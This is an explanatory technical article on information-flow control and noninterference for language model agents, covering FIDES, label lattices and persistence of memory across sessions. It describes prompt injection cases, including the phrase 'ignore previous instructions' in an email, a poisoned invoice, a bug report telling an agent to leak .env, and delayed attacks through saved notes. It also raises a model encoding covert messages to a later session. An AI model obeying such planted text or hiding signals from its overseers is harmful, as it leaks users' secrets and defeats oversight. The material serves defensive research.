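# Information-flow control and noninterference for tool-using language model agents

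## What noninterference means, and why sessions complicate it

Noninterference is a formal security property that a computer system has when nothing one party does or knows affects what another party can observe. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for machines that several users share. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language model agents, programs in which a language model reads emails, files and web pages and then acts through software tools. They enforce it, or something close to it, with information-flow control (IFC), which attaches labels to data, carries the labels through a computation, and uses them to allow or refuse actions.

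Much of this work looks at one run of an agent at a time. In practice, agents also leave files, memory entries, tickets and the like for later runs to use, so information can reach a new run long after the run that produced it has ended. A guarantee about each run is therefore not, in general, a guarantee about the series.

### How an agent works, and how an attacker can steer it

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program around it and supplies descriptions of tools, which are functions such as "read the latest emails" or "send a message". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop this program runs. The program sends the model the whole conversation, and the model replies with either prose for the user or a tool request, which gives the tool's name and arguments.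 If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with prose.

In this loop, the surrounding program, not the model, runs or refuses each requested tool call. A policy check, which is a test in ordinary code of whether the call may go ahead, therefore naturally goes just before the call. The planner is the part of the agent that picks the next tool call. Costa and colleagues also include a datastore in their model, which holds the data outside the conversation that tools read and write, such as the contents of a mailbox or disk. A session is one run of the agent from an empty conversation to the end of the loop. Persistent state is anything a session writes where a later session can read it.

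Prompt injection works because the model receives both its instructions and its data as text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email in the mailbox contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email to an attacker's address. That sentence enters the conversation as part of a tool result, and the model may follow it as though the user had written it, even though the attacker never talks to the agent. Developers can train models to resist planted text, or filter it out, but Costa and colleagues point out that such defences make attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out.

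An attack does not need to contain an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that carries the attacker's account number. An agent that pays it may take the steps the user wanted, in the right order, and still send the money to the attacker.

### The definition of 1982

The usual way to protect a file is access control, a rule about who may open it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes such a rule as a gate that allows or denies access to each resource. The rule does not control what happens to the contents afterwards. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program that has legitimate reasons to read a customer's financial records and to send billing data to its vendor. The customer cannot tell whether the records are hidden in the billing data. Similarly, an employer whose assistant may read a salary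 file and send email cannot tell whether salary data are hidden in the emails.

Goguen and Meseguer approached the problem from the observer's end. They describe a machine by its users, its states, the commands that change the state, and an output function that fixes what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the machine has run w from its starting state, and delete(G, w) for the same sequence without the commands of a group of users G. The group G does not interfere with another group H when

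view(u, w) = view(u, delete(G, w)), for every sequence w and every user u in H.

Noninterference requires that observers see the same output when the machine is run again without the hidden users' actions. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains this as an experiment. After the sequence of actions has run, the observer performs some action and looks at the output. If any such experiment can distinguish the full sequence from the shortened one, the hidden users have interfered. Rushby also stresses that the definition is only a statement of policy and leaves open how to enforce it.

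One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples applies directly to agents that keep notes. Suppose that the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file F must not interfere with user u. Then no such command may change what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, u must still get the response that it does not exist, whatever anyone has since done to it, because a file's existence is itself information.

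The definition rests on three assumptions, which Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists: the starting state holds nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and people learn things only through outputs. The slides then raise the problem of a system whose files already store sensitive information. An agent that starts a session with a note from an earlier session on disk is such a system.

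Later authors therefore moved the secret into the starting state. In the form that Smith gives, a program begins with a memory whose variables are either secret or public. Call two memories µ and ν publicly equal, written µ ≈ ν, if they agree on every public variable, and write c(µ) for the memory that program c leaves behind after starting from µ. The program satisfies noninterference if

µ ≈ ν implies c(µ) ≈ c(ν), whenever both runs finish.

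A program satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs, while keeping its public inputs the same, never changes its public outputs. An observer who sees only those outputs can then infer nothing about the secrets. This definition works for deterministic programs. Programs that use randomness or may not terminate need a more careful one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper that presents a programming language for agents, proves a noninterference theorem that allows the model's replies to be random. In the examples below, it is simplest to treat the model as a fixed function from text to text, as Costa and colleagues do in their proofs.

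### Why a log cannot settle the matter

Both definitions compare two runs. Whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in another, so an auditor cannot check noninterference by searching a single log. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts noninterference with the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An auditor can check that rule on a single log by looking for a network write anywhere after a file read.

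Two assistants each read the salary file and then send an outsider a message. The first sends "Thursday works" whatever the file contains. The second sends "Thursday works" if the salary is above 100,000 and "Friday works" otherwise. The first has noninterference with respect to the salary, while the second leaks one bit of it. If the salary is 120,000, both leave identical logs, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell which assistant produced it.

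Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a requirement that a single run can satisfy or break, and a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Every information-flow policy they surveyed was a hyperproperty and none was a trace property, but they do not claim this as a theorem because the term "information-flow policy" has no universally accepted definition. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) still introduces the field by observing that individual runs are not enough to judge information flow.

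Their work also shows that removing some of a secure system's permitted behaviours can make it insecure. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. Every run of a version that always outputs the secret bit is also a possible run of the original, yet that version leaks the whole secret. Removing behaviours cannot break a rule like the one about network writes.

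Replaying an agent with a different salary can expose a leak, since two runs with different public results are enough to prove one. Matching results prove little, because noninterference must hold for all pairs of secrets and all requests. The practical alternative is to use labels to restrict the agent so that changing a secret can never change the public results.

### Labels, the lattice and taint tracking

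A label records who may observe a piece of data and what sources influenced it (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026). The first is the data's confidentiality, whose basic values are public and secret, and the second is its integrity, whose basic values are trusted and untrusted. Costa and colleagues combine these values into four labels.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | the user's own request | a salary file |
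| Untrusted | an email from an outsider | a summary of that email and the salary file together |

The four labels form a lattice, an ordering in which data may flow only towards more restrictive labels. Trusted public data are at the bottom and may flow anywhere. Untrusted secret data are at the top and may flow only to places that may receive data that are both untrusted and secret. The salary file, which is trusted but secret, and the outsider's email, which is public but untrusted, have labels that are not comparable, so data may not flow from either label to the other.

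The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that covers data from both sources. Secret joined with public gives secret, and trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. A text made from the salary file and the outsider's email is therefore secret and untrusted, although neither source was both. Labels can also list names. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a text that draws on both, so the join of two reader lists is their intersection. For integrity, Costa and colleagues use labels that list everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such lists is their union, so if the lists above named possible writers instead of readers, all four people would count as possible authors of the combined text.

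Taint tracking means propagating these labels at run time. Each tool result arrives with the labels of its sources. When the program adds the result to the conversation, the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's. The model's next reply takes the label of everything the model has just read, because nobody can reliably tell which input words influenced which output words. If the reply is a tool call, the policy check compares its labels with what the tool permits and may, for example, block an email that would send secret text to an outsider. If the call goes ahead, its result and any data it writes to the datastore take the labels of the call and of whatever the tool read.

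This errs on the side of caution, and the restrictions accumulate. One untrusted email in the conversation makes every later reply untrusted, whether or not the model used it. This tendency is known as label creep, and Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, judge that it makes purely run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. Developers can reduce the effect by labelling smaller pieces of the context, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists choosing those pieces as an open difficulty, since a language model reads its whole context as a single stream.

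### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow passes information by copying or transforming data. In this two-line program the variable `draft` starts out public:

```
draft = salary
send(outsider, draft)
```

Taint tracking handles it easily. The first line gives `draft` the label of `salary`, and the check before the second line blocks secret data from going to an outsider.

An implicit flow passes information by which action the program takes, or by whether it takes one at all:

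```
draft = "Friday works"
if salary > 100000: draft = "Thursday works"
```

No part of the salary ever enters `draft`, but whoever receives the draft learns whether the salary exceeds 100,000. A careful tracker can catch this leak only if the assignment runs. If the salary is 120,000, the program assigns to `draft` under a condition that depends on a secret, so the tracker can mark `draft` as secret. If the salary is 90,000, the program skips the assignment, so the tracker has nothing to act on and `draft` stays public. The outsider reads "Friday works" and learns that the salary is at most 100,000. Sabelfeld and Myers use a similar program to show the weakness of run-time enforcement, which monitors only the path the program takes and so misses leaks that depend on the path it skips.

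They describe two ways to prevent this leak. The tracker can treat everything after the condition as secret for the rest of the run, but this speeds up label creep. Or a compiler can inspect every branch before the program starts, including those a given run will skip. Agents are harder for a compiler to check because many of their branches aren't in the code. Which tool the model calls, if any, can depend on the salary it has read. Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference because it rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones. Programs can also leak information through running time and other covert channels, which aren't meant to carry it.

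### The integrity version

Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with the observation that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality. Just as secret data must not flow to the wrong destinations, trusted actions must not depend on the wrong sources. The two-run definition carries over, with untrusted inputs taking the place of secret ones. A system has noninterference for integrity if any two runs with the same trusted inputs produce the same trusted actions, even when their untrusted inputs differ.

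A successful prompt injection violates noninterference. The email assistant sends different mail when its mailbox contains the planted instruction than when it contains a harmless message. The poisoned invoice also violates noninterference, as long as the arguments of a payment count as part of the action. If only the choice and order of the tool calls counted, the agent would pass the test even though the attacker received the money. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the designer counts as part of a trusted action.

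Taken literally, noninterference forbids much ordinary work. A user who says "reply to this customer" wants the reply to depend on what the customer wrote, and a login screen has to react differently to right and wrong passwords. Designers therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers the confidentiality label of a chosen piece of data, and endorsement raises its level of trust. Most debate about practical systems is over who may grant these exceptions and how much information they allow through.

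Sabelfeld and Myers note one way in which integrity does not mirror confidentiality. A system can damage integrity without any contact with the outside world, by computing something wrongly. A model's output labeled "trusted" may therefore still be mistaken, because the label means only that no untrusted source fed into it.

### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose an office assistant works in sessions. On Monday it reads an email from an outsider, which is untrusted and public, and a salary file, which is trusted and secret. It writes a short note for later use. When the session ends, the operator deletes the conversation and wipes the sandbox, the isolated machine on which the session ran. The note stays, because without it the assistant would start each day with no record of earlier work. On Tuesday a new request from the user starts a fresh session, in which the assistant reads the note and can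 send email.

Girrens and Wang give a similar example. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. An attacker has put a malicious instruction and a false account number into the invoice. If the planner reads the stored text on Tuesday and follows the instruction, Girrens and Wang call this a delayed planning attack. If the plan is sound but the payment uses the stored account number, they call it a delayed execution attack.

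Noninterference for the pair of sessions takes only a little notation. Let e be the email, s the salary and q Tuesday's request. Monday's session turns the email and the salary into a note, M(e, s). Tuesday's session turns a note n and a request into a list of tool calls, T(n, q). Write pub(…) for the part of that list an outsider can observe, which is the mail that goes to outside addresses, and act(…) for the calls that only trusted data may influence. To keep the example small, suppose that Monday's session sends no mail and that Tuesday's reads nothing but the note and the request. The salary stays confidential across the two days if

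pub(T(M(e, s), q)) = pub(T(M(e, s′), q)), for every e and q and any two salaries s and s′.

The email's author has no influence across the two days if

act(T(M(e, s), q)) = act(T(M(e′, s), q)), for every s and q and any two emails e and e′.

Neither formula includes Monday's conversation or sandbox. Wiping them is useful because it stops information from flowing through them, but information can still flow through the note, as it does in the formulas.

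### Two secure sessions that leak together

Checking each session separately does not show that the pair is safe. One bit is enough for a counterexample. Let b be 1 if the salary is above 100,000 and 0 otherwise.

Monday's session writes b into the note and labels the note secret. Two runs of the session that differ only in b start with the same public data. The session changes none of that data, so the runs also end with the same public data, and the session therefore satisfies noninterference.

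Overnight, the storage system loses the note's label but keeps its text. When the program reads the unlabeled file on Tuesday, it treats it as public.

Tuesday's session mails the note to an outsider. The note now counts as public, so any two runs of the session that agree on all public data have the same note and send the same mail. Tuesday's session therefore also satisfies noninterference.

When the two days run in sequence, the outsider receives a 0 if b is 0 and a 1 if b is 1. The runs with b = 0 and b = 1 start with the same public data but end with different public mail, so the two days together violate noninterference through an explicit flow of the entire secret.

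Both separate proofs are correct. Tuesday's labels limit its proof to pairs of Tuesdays that start with the same note. Two Mondays with different bits produce different notes, so the proof doesn't cover the case where the leak occurs.

The repair is for Tuesday's session to treat as public only what Monday's session also treated as public. If two runs of Monday's session start with equal public data, Monday's guarantee ensures that they end with equal public data. That data includes everything Tuesday's session treats as public, so the two Tuesday runs also start with equal public data, and Tuesday's guarantee ensures that they end with equal public data. The two sessions together therefore satisfy noninterference. For programs whose compilers check labels, Sabelfeld and Myers state the general condition that secure parts combine into a secure whole as long as the labels on their shared boundary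 agree. In the example, that boundary is the note. If the note kept its secret label, Tuesday's session as written would no longer satisfy noninterference, and a policy check would refuse the mail.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond simple cases. CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2015), the page of a research project Clarkson led, calls building secure systems from secure components an important unsolved problem.

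The same argument applies to integrity. Suppose Monday's session copies a sentence from the outsider's email into the note and correctly labels it untrusted. If the label is lost overnight and Tuesday's program treats its own notes as trusted, Tuesday's session may obey the sentence without breaking any rule the program enforces. A developer can cause this by accident. In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, the opening messages of a conversation, from the developer and the user, are normally labelled trusted and public, the most permissive of the four labels. A program that simply pastes the saved note into the opening message gives the note that label too, whatever label it had on Monday.

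Girrens and Wang built a system that keeps labels from one session to the next. It saves each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of what the result is. AgentDojo, the usual benchmark in this field, consists of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. Its tasks reset the agent's state, so it can't test attacks that wait for a later session, and a good score is evidence about single sessions only. Girrens and Wang therefore extended it with several successive requests, and the attack they tried succeeded in 0.2% of cases. Switching on the label checks also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because the checks refused plans that passed untrusted tool results to consequential actions. Both results come from the system's own designers and from one style of attack, but label creep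 would lead one to expect a drop in completed tasks.

### What to ask of a design

For any design that lets the note survive the night, the example yields three questions.

1. Can the email's author steer Tuesday's actions? This is the integrity formula. The answer turns on whether the note is still untrusted when Tuesday's session opens it, and on what an untrusted note may influence.
2. Can the salary get out on Tuesday? This is the confidentiality formula. A full answer has to include implicit flows, such as a note that exists only when the salary is high.
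3. Can Monday's session pass on a message of its own? Costa and colleagues count the model itself among the trusted components, so in their scheme a note that the model writes before reading anything sensitive is trusted and public, and no label check stands in its way. If the model chose its wording so as to signal something to Tuesday's session, both formulas above could still hold. To rule such a message out by noninterference, a designer would have to make Tuesday's actions independent of every choice Monday's model made in writing the note, and a note of that kind would be of no use to anyone.

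## FIDES, Microsoft's planner with labelled data and hidden variables

FIDES is an agent design that Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built on the labels and planning loop described above. Its planner often works with names that stand for risky data, without seeing the data. The published tests cover only single sessions and do not exercise the map that records the label of everything in the datastore. Whether FIDES protects a session from risky data stored in an earlier one depends on that map.

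### The planning loop, step by step

From one step to the next, the loop carries the planner's internal state, the datastore with its label map, and the latest message with its label. At each step, the planner takes the message and either queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes with an answer for the user.

When the planner queries the model, the reply takes the label of the conversation, as in the first section. The program also joins this label with the one on the tool descriptions, but the descriptions are normally trusted and public, so the label doesn't change.

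Before a tool call runs, FIDES checks the label on the choice of tool and the label on each argument against the policy. These labels may differ. If the check fails, the published algorithm aborts the run. In the experiments described below, the program instead blocked the call and notified the planner, which could then try something else.

If the check succeeds, the tool runs, and the program works out a label for the result. Write R(f) for the datastore items that tool f may read, W(f) for the items it may write, and τ for the label map, so that τ(x) is the label of item x. Then

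label of the result = join of the label on the choice of f, the labels on all its arguments, and τ(x) for every x in R(f).

The program also sets τ(x) to this same label for every item x in W(f).

A basic planner puts every tool result straight into the conversation. If the office assistant uses one, its conversation becomes untrusted when it reads the outsider's email. If the model then requests the salary file, that request is also untrusted, because a sentence in the email may have prompted it. The file's contents therefore enter the conversation as untrusted and secret, although the file on disk is still trusted and secret. Any note the assistant then writes is also untrusted and secret.

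When a tool writes to a note, the note's new label replaces the old one in τ. If a tool appends a line to an existing note, the note must therefore count as both read and written. Otherwise, appending one public line would relabel a secret note as public.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check. The first covers consequential actions, such as paying a bill, and permits a call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The second covers confidentiality and permits a call that sends data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data.

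Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about putting these ideas into products, gives an example of the second policy. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the list would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

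Neither email contains an attack, which is why the two policies are worth distinguishing. The confidentiality policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. A hijacked agent still can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The policy on consequential actions, used alone, allows a call to release secrets whenever a trusted context produced it, on the assumption that the user intended the release. Researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker cannot trigger the release.

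The experiments used looser versions. For sending money, changing a password, deleting a file and most other tools with side effects, the check looked only at the label on the choice of tool and ignored the labels on the arguments. An email or a chat message could go out if it passed either policy, so a trusted context was enough to send secrets to someone outside the reader list. (The experimenters added one restriction, under which a message containing an untrusted link failed the confidentiality check.)

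If the user asks the agent to pay the poisoned invoice, and the planner passes the account number along without reading it, the decision to send money is trusted but the account number is untrusted. The strict policy refuses the payment, while the version used in the experiments allows it and the attacker gets the money.

### Hiding results in variables

FIDES reduces label creep by checking each tool result before the planner sees it. If the conversation's label already covers the label on a piece of the result, FIDES adds the piece to the conversation unchanged. If the piece would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in the planner's memory under a new name and shows the planner only the name. NeuroTaint and APPA, discussed later, try to track labels more finely.

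FIDES applies the check recursively to the fields of a structured result. For a list of emails, the planner might see the dates, which the mail system sets, and a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of a subject line. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and attaches the text's label to that argument. A call to `send_message` can therefore have a trusted recipient, taken from the user's request, and an untrusted body, taken from a web search.

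An older type of planner hides every result, while FIDES hides only those that would raise the conversation's label. This is equally secure and lets the planner see more. However, the protection weakens once the planner opens an untrusted text, because further untrusted texts no longer raise the label and FIDES stops hiding them.

Many tasks require reading the hidden text. For these, FIDES gives the planner a tool called `query_llm`, which sends a question and the contents of some variables to a quarantined model, a separate model call with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of the variables used in the query. This split between planner and quarantined model is known as the dual-LLM pattern, and CaMeL takes it further. An instruction planted in an email can still spoil the answer, for example by making the quarantined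 model return an empty summary, but it cannot make that model call a tool.

A second tool, `inspect`, puts a variable's contents into the conversation and raises the conversation's label accordingly. The planner needs it whenever the next step depends on those contents.

### Limiting what an answer can carry

Opening a variable is less dangerous if the variable can hold very little information. When the planner queries the quarantined model, it can require an answer of a given type. Constrained decoding enforces this by letting the model produce only text that fits a set format. The type then becomes part of the label. FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry, from booleans to enumerations (choices from a fixed list) to free strings. A label might read "untrusted, public, boolean", and a policy can accept untrusted booleans where it would refuse untrusted strings.

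Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to read the top three emails, check for a meeting request, and create a calendar event if there is one. A basic planner reads the emails and then calls `set_event` from an untrusted context, so the policy refuses the call. A planner that hides the emails and never opens anything has the opposite problem, because it cannot tell whether to create an event. FIDES makes five calls:

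```
1. read_emails(number=3)
2. query_llm("check for meeting", #read_emails_0, output=bool)
3. inspect(#query_llm_0)
4. query_llm("extract event details", #read_emails_0, output=event_details)
5. set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

Call 1 returns the emails, which are untrusted, so FIDES hides them from the planner. In call 2 the quarantined model reads the emails and returns true or false, which FIDES also hides. Call 3 adds this answer to the conversation, so the only outsider-influenced content there is a boolean. If the answer is false, the planner stops. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants in call 4, and call 5 passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner.

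Call 5 comes from an untrusted context, so the strict policy would refuse it. Costa and colleagues suggest a weaker policy that accepts the call because a single boolean is unlikely to carry an injection. That policy must also accept the event details, which are untrusted text, so the outsider still decides when the meeting takes place and who is invited. But the email can only influence whether the planner creates the event, and can't make it call some other tool.

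The type limits the size of each answer but not the number of answers. A planner that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about a salary and opens every answer can learn up to a hundred bits. The type in its label is still boolean, because joining two booleans gives a boolean. A designer who wants to cap the total number of bits has to count the opened answers separately.

### Explicit secrecy

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues claim for the loop is explicit secrecy. To state it, fix which datastore items are public and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two datastores agree on all of them. Run the agent from d₁, and let g be the function that applies the effects of exactly the tool calls it made, in the same order and with the same arguments, to any datastore. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if

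d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂), for every d₁, every partial run from d₁ and every d₂.

Under noninterference, the agent runs again from d₂, where it may read a different salary and make different calls. Under explicit secrecy, we replay on d₂ the calls that the agent made from d₁. If one of those calls copies the salary file to a public page, the two public pages differ and the agent violates explicit secrecy. Suppose instead that the agent posts "Thursday works" when the salary is high and "Friday works" when it is low. Replaying the first run posts "Thursday works" in both cases, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, although anyone who reads the page learns something about the salary.

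The published definition is more lenient than the labels meant to enforce it. Because g keeps the arguments of each call fixed, a salary that the model read and then typed into an email counts as a constant, so the email also passes. The labels catch both this email and the "Thursday works" message, since everything the model writes after reading the salary is labelled secret. The labels do have a gap, which concerns calls that the agent does *not* make and reappears in the running example.

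Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because they think it would come close to forbidding any tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secret data. For example, an assistant that had opened the salary file could no longer post a lunch menu. They point out that other practical systems have settled for explicit secrecy, including TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. Their model does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

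The objection is strongest for a planner that reads every result. If secret results stay in variables that the planner never opens, its later choices can't depend on them, and many of those later calls would satisfy noninterference too. FIDES's hiding mechanism therefore weakens the case for accepting a weaker guarantee than noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* does prove noninterference for its own language.

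### Results on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. They paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment and averaged the results over five runs. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions to use them. They mainly used GPT-4o, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for comparison.

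AgentDojo has no labels, so the experimenters added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task plants text in it. For confidentiality, they labelled each email as readable by its sender and recipients. FIDES hid results that were less trusted than the conversation, but not results that were only more secret. It ran without the limits on output types, which few of the benchmark's tasks need.

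Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against AgentDojo's best existing defence, which has the model discard unneeded tools before it starts. With policy checks, none succeeded against any planner. These counts come from a manual review of AgentDojo's automatic scoring, which had recorded 160 successes against the basic planner, 23 against FIDES without checks, and 3 against FIDES with checks. The reviewers excluded attacks in which the policy had blocked the tool, actions that the policy allowed and they considered harmless, and injections that only change what the agent tells the user, such as one that makes it effusively praise a particular hotel.

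The 21 successes show that hiding is not enough, since without a policy check the planner can open an untrusted variable and continue. The zero successes with checks are good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but weaker evidence about a real deployment, because the experimenters based the labels on where the attacks were. In one banking task, the agent must change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious by its amount and changed the password. The amount was labelled trusted, although in real life outsiders can choose the amounts they transfer.

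The checks cost a good deal of usefulness. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
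| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

With checks on, FIDES beats the basic planner in every environment except travel. Averaged over all four environments, its lead is about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The basic planner does better in travel because many of the tasks there use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, and these tasks don't leak any. It therefore runs into few refusals, while FIDES still has to work through variables, which GPT-4o handled badly. The basic planner's lead in travel was 32 points with GPT-4o but only 7 with o1.

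With GPT-4o, FIDES with checks had an average task completion rate about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected basic planner. With o1, the gap was about 23 points. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest. Some of it is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Other failures were the model's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names or opening a list of Slack channels that it didn't need. Both models are now old, and a stronger one would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the intended refusals would remain.

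### The release in Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) presents an experimental version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The checks run as middleware, code between the model and the tools. Content is either trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality level is public, private, or user identity (for data such as credentials). A developer can bar a tool from running in an untrusted context or set the highest confidentiality level it accepts.

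The post gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that ends with instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The report is untrusted and public. If the model follows the instructions and reads the file, the middleware allows the call but marks the conversation as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the middleware then blocks the comment or, if the developer prefers, asks the user to approve it.

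By default, this version hides all untrusted results and offers a quarantined model to process them. It has no limits based on output types. Microsoft's post on information-flow control lists constrained decoding and finer labels as future work.

Any such system needs a rule for data that nobody has labelled. According to the release post, if a developer forgets to label a tool, its output counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now gives a safer default for such output, untrusted and public. But according to the same page, unlabelled content that doesn't come from a tool counts as trusted and public.

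That difference matters for memory. If Tuesday's assistant fetches Monday's note with an unlabelled file-reading tool, the note is correctly treated as untrusted but also treated as public, so the salary in it loses its protection. If a memory component inserts the note directly into the conversation without a label, the note is treated as both public and trusted, which is the pasted-note accident from the first section.

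Microsoft's general safety advice on stored content is mostly about securing the storage. It lists chat history and memories among the possible entry points for attacks. It warns that restoring a session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input, and that someone who tampers with the storage could change a message's role to make the model trust it more. It tells developers to treat saved sessions as sensitive and to control access to them. This advice is sound, but it protects against someone who breaks into the storage. The text of Monday's email gets into storage without a break-in, because the assistant itself writes the outsider's words into the note.

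The FIDES documentation defines the context label as covering what the model has read "in this run" and gives no rule for content that one run stores and another reads. Microsoft's guide to sessions shows that a developer can save an Agent Framework session and restore it later. A developer who does this has to make sure that the labels are restored with the text.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on labels for data from code repositories. The labels mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. They depend on where the data are stored rather than where they came from, so if an assistant copies untrusted text into a file in a private repository, and no policy prevents the write, the text will be labelled trusted the next time it is read.

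### Who enforces the policy?

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to FIDES in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, which presents a rival defence called FlowSeal. They state that in FIDES the language model carries out all policy enforcement. If so, anyone who could confuse the model could get past the policy.

In the published algorithm, a line of ordinary code checks the policy after the planner picks a call and before the tool runs. The labels it reads come from joins that code also computes. The model doesn't decide whether the check runs or what the result is, so the objection doesn't apply to the algorithm as published. The Agent Framework release works the same way. The model does decide what to call, what to ask the quarantined model and which variables to open, and with the policy checks switched off, FIDES relies almost entirely on those decisions. The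 objection would be fair for that configuration, which let 21 injections through.

Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES because, they explain, it serves a different purpose and they couldn't plug it into their benchmarks. Their attacks are still a useful challenge for it because they contain no injected commands. In one, an outsider sets up a shared page and invites the agent to add its notes on a third person's health. A strict confidentiality policy would refuse the write because the outsider can read the page but isn't allowed to see the notes. The looser rule from the AgentDojo experiments might let it through, because it accepts any message produced in a trusted context, even if the recipients aren't allowed to read the contents. In that case, FIDES would be enforcing its policy correctly, but the policy would be too weak.

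In another attack, the outsider fills a page with true and false entries about the victim and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, leaving only the true ones. The agent writes nothing secret but reveals the information through its choice of what to delete. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy does not cover. Whether FIDES would stop it depends on whether the policy treats a deletion on a shared page as sending data to everyone who can see the page. In the AgentDojo experiments, the rule for deleting files depended only on trust.

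FlowSeal's code sends every outgoing call through a check, but when an unknown recipient might receive protected data, FlowSeal relies on a separate language model to judge whether the text reveals any. Its confidentiality theorem does not cover that model's mistakes.

### Monday's note under FIDES

On Monday, the user asks the assistant for a short note on the day's business. The planner reads the outsider's email and the salary file. The email would make the conversation untrusted and the file would make it secret, so the published design hides both in variables. The planner has the quarantined model draft a note from them, and the draft goes into a third variable, which is untrusted and secret. The planner then calls `write_note` with the name of that variable, and FIDES replaces the name with the text. If the policy checks only who chose this call, the call writes the note to disk, and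 τ correctly marks the note as untrusted and secret.

When the session ends, the operator wipes the planner's memory, including the hidden variables. The note stays on disk as plain text, and from then on only its entry in τ distinguishes it from a note the user wrote.

If the operator saves τ and loads it on Tuesday, the protection still applies. When the assistant reads the note, FIDES hides it in a new variable because the note would raise the label of the fresh conversation, so the planner never sees any instruction the outsider planted. A strict confidentiality policy blocks the assistant from mailing the note to anyone who isn't allowed to read the salary file.

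The published loop does not specify where a new session gets its τ. Costa and colleagues assume that labels are either attached to the data or can be inferred from them. In their experiments, code wrapped around each tool inferred the labels afresh every time the tool read data. Such a wrapper could mark every saved note as untrusted, which would keep the outsider from steering Tuesday's planner. Protecting the salary would be much harder, because nothing about a text file called "Monday" shows that one of its sentences came from a secret document. The wrapper would have to treat all notes as secret or risk letting the salary out.

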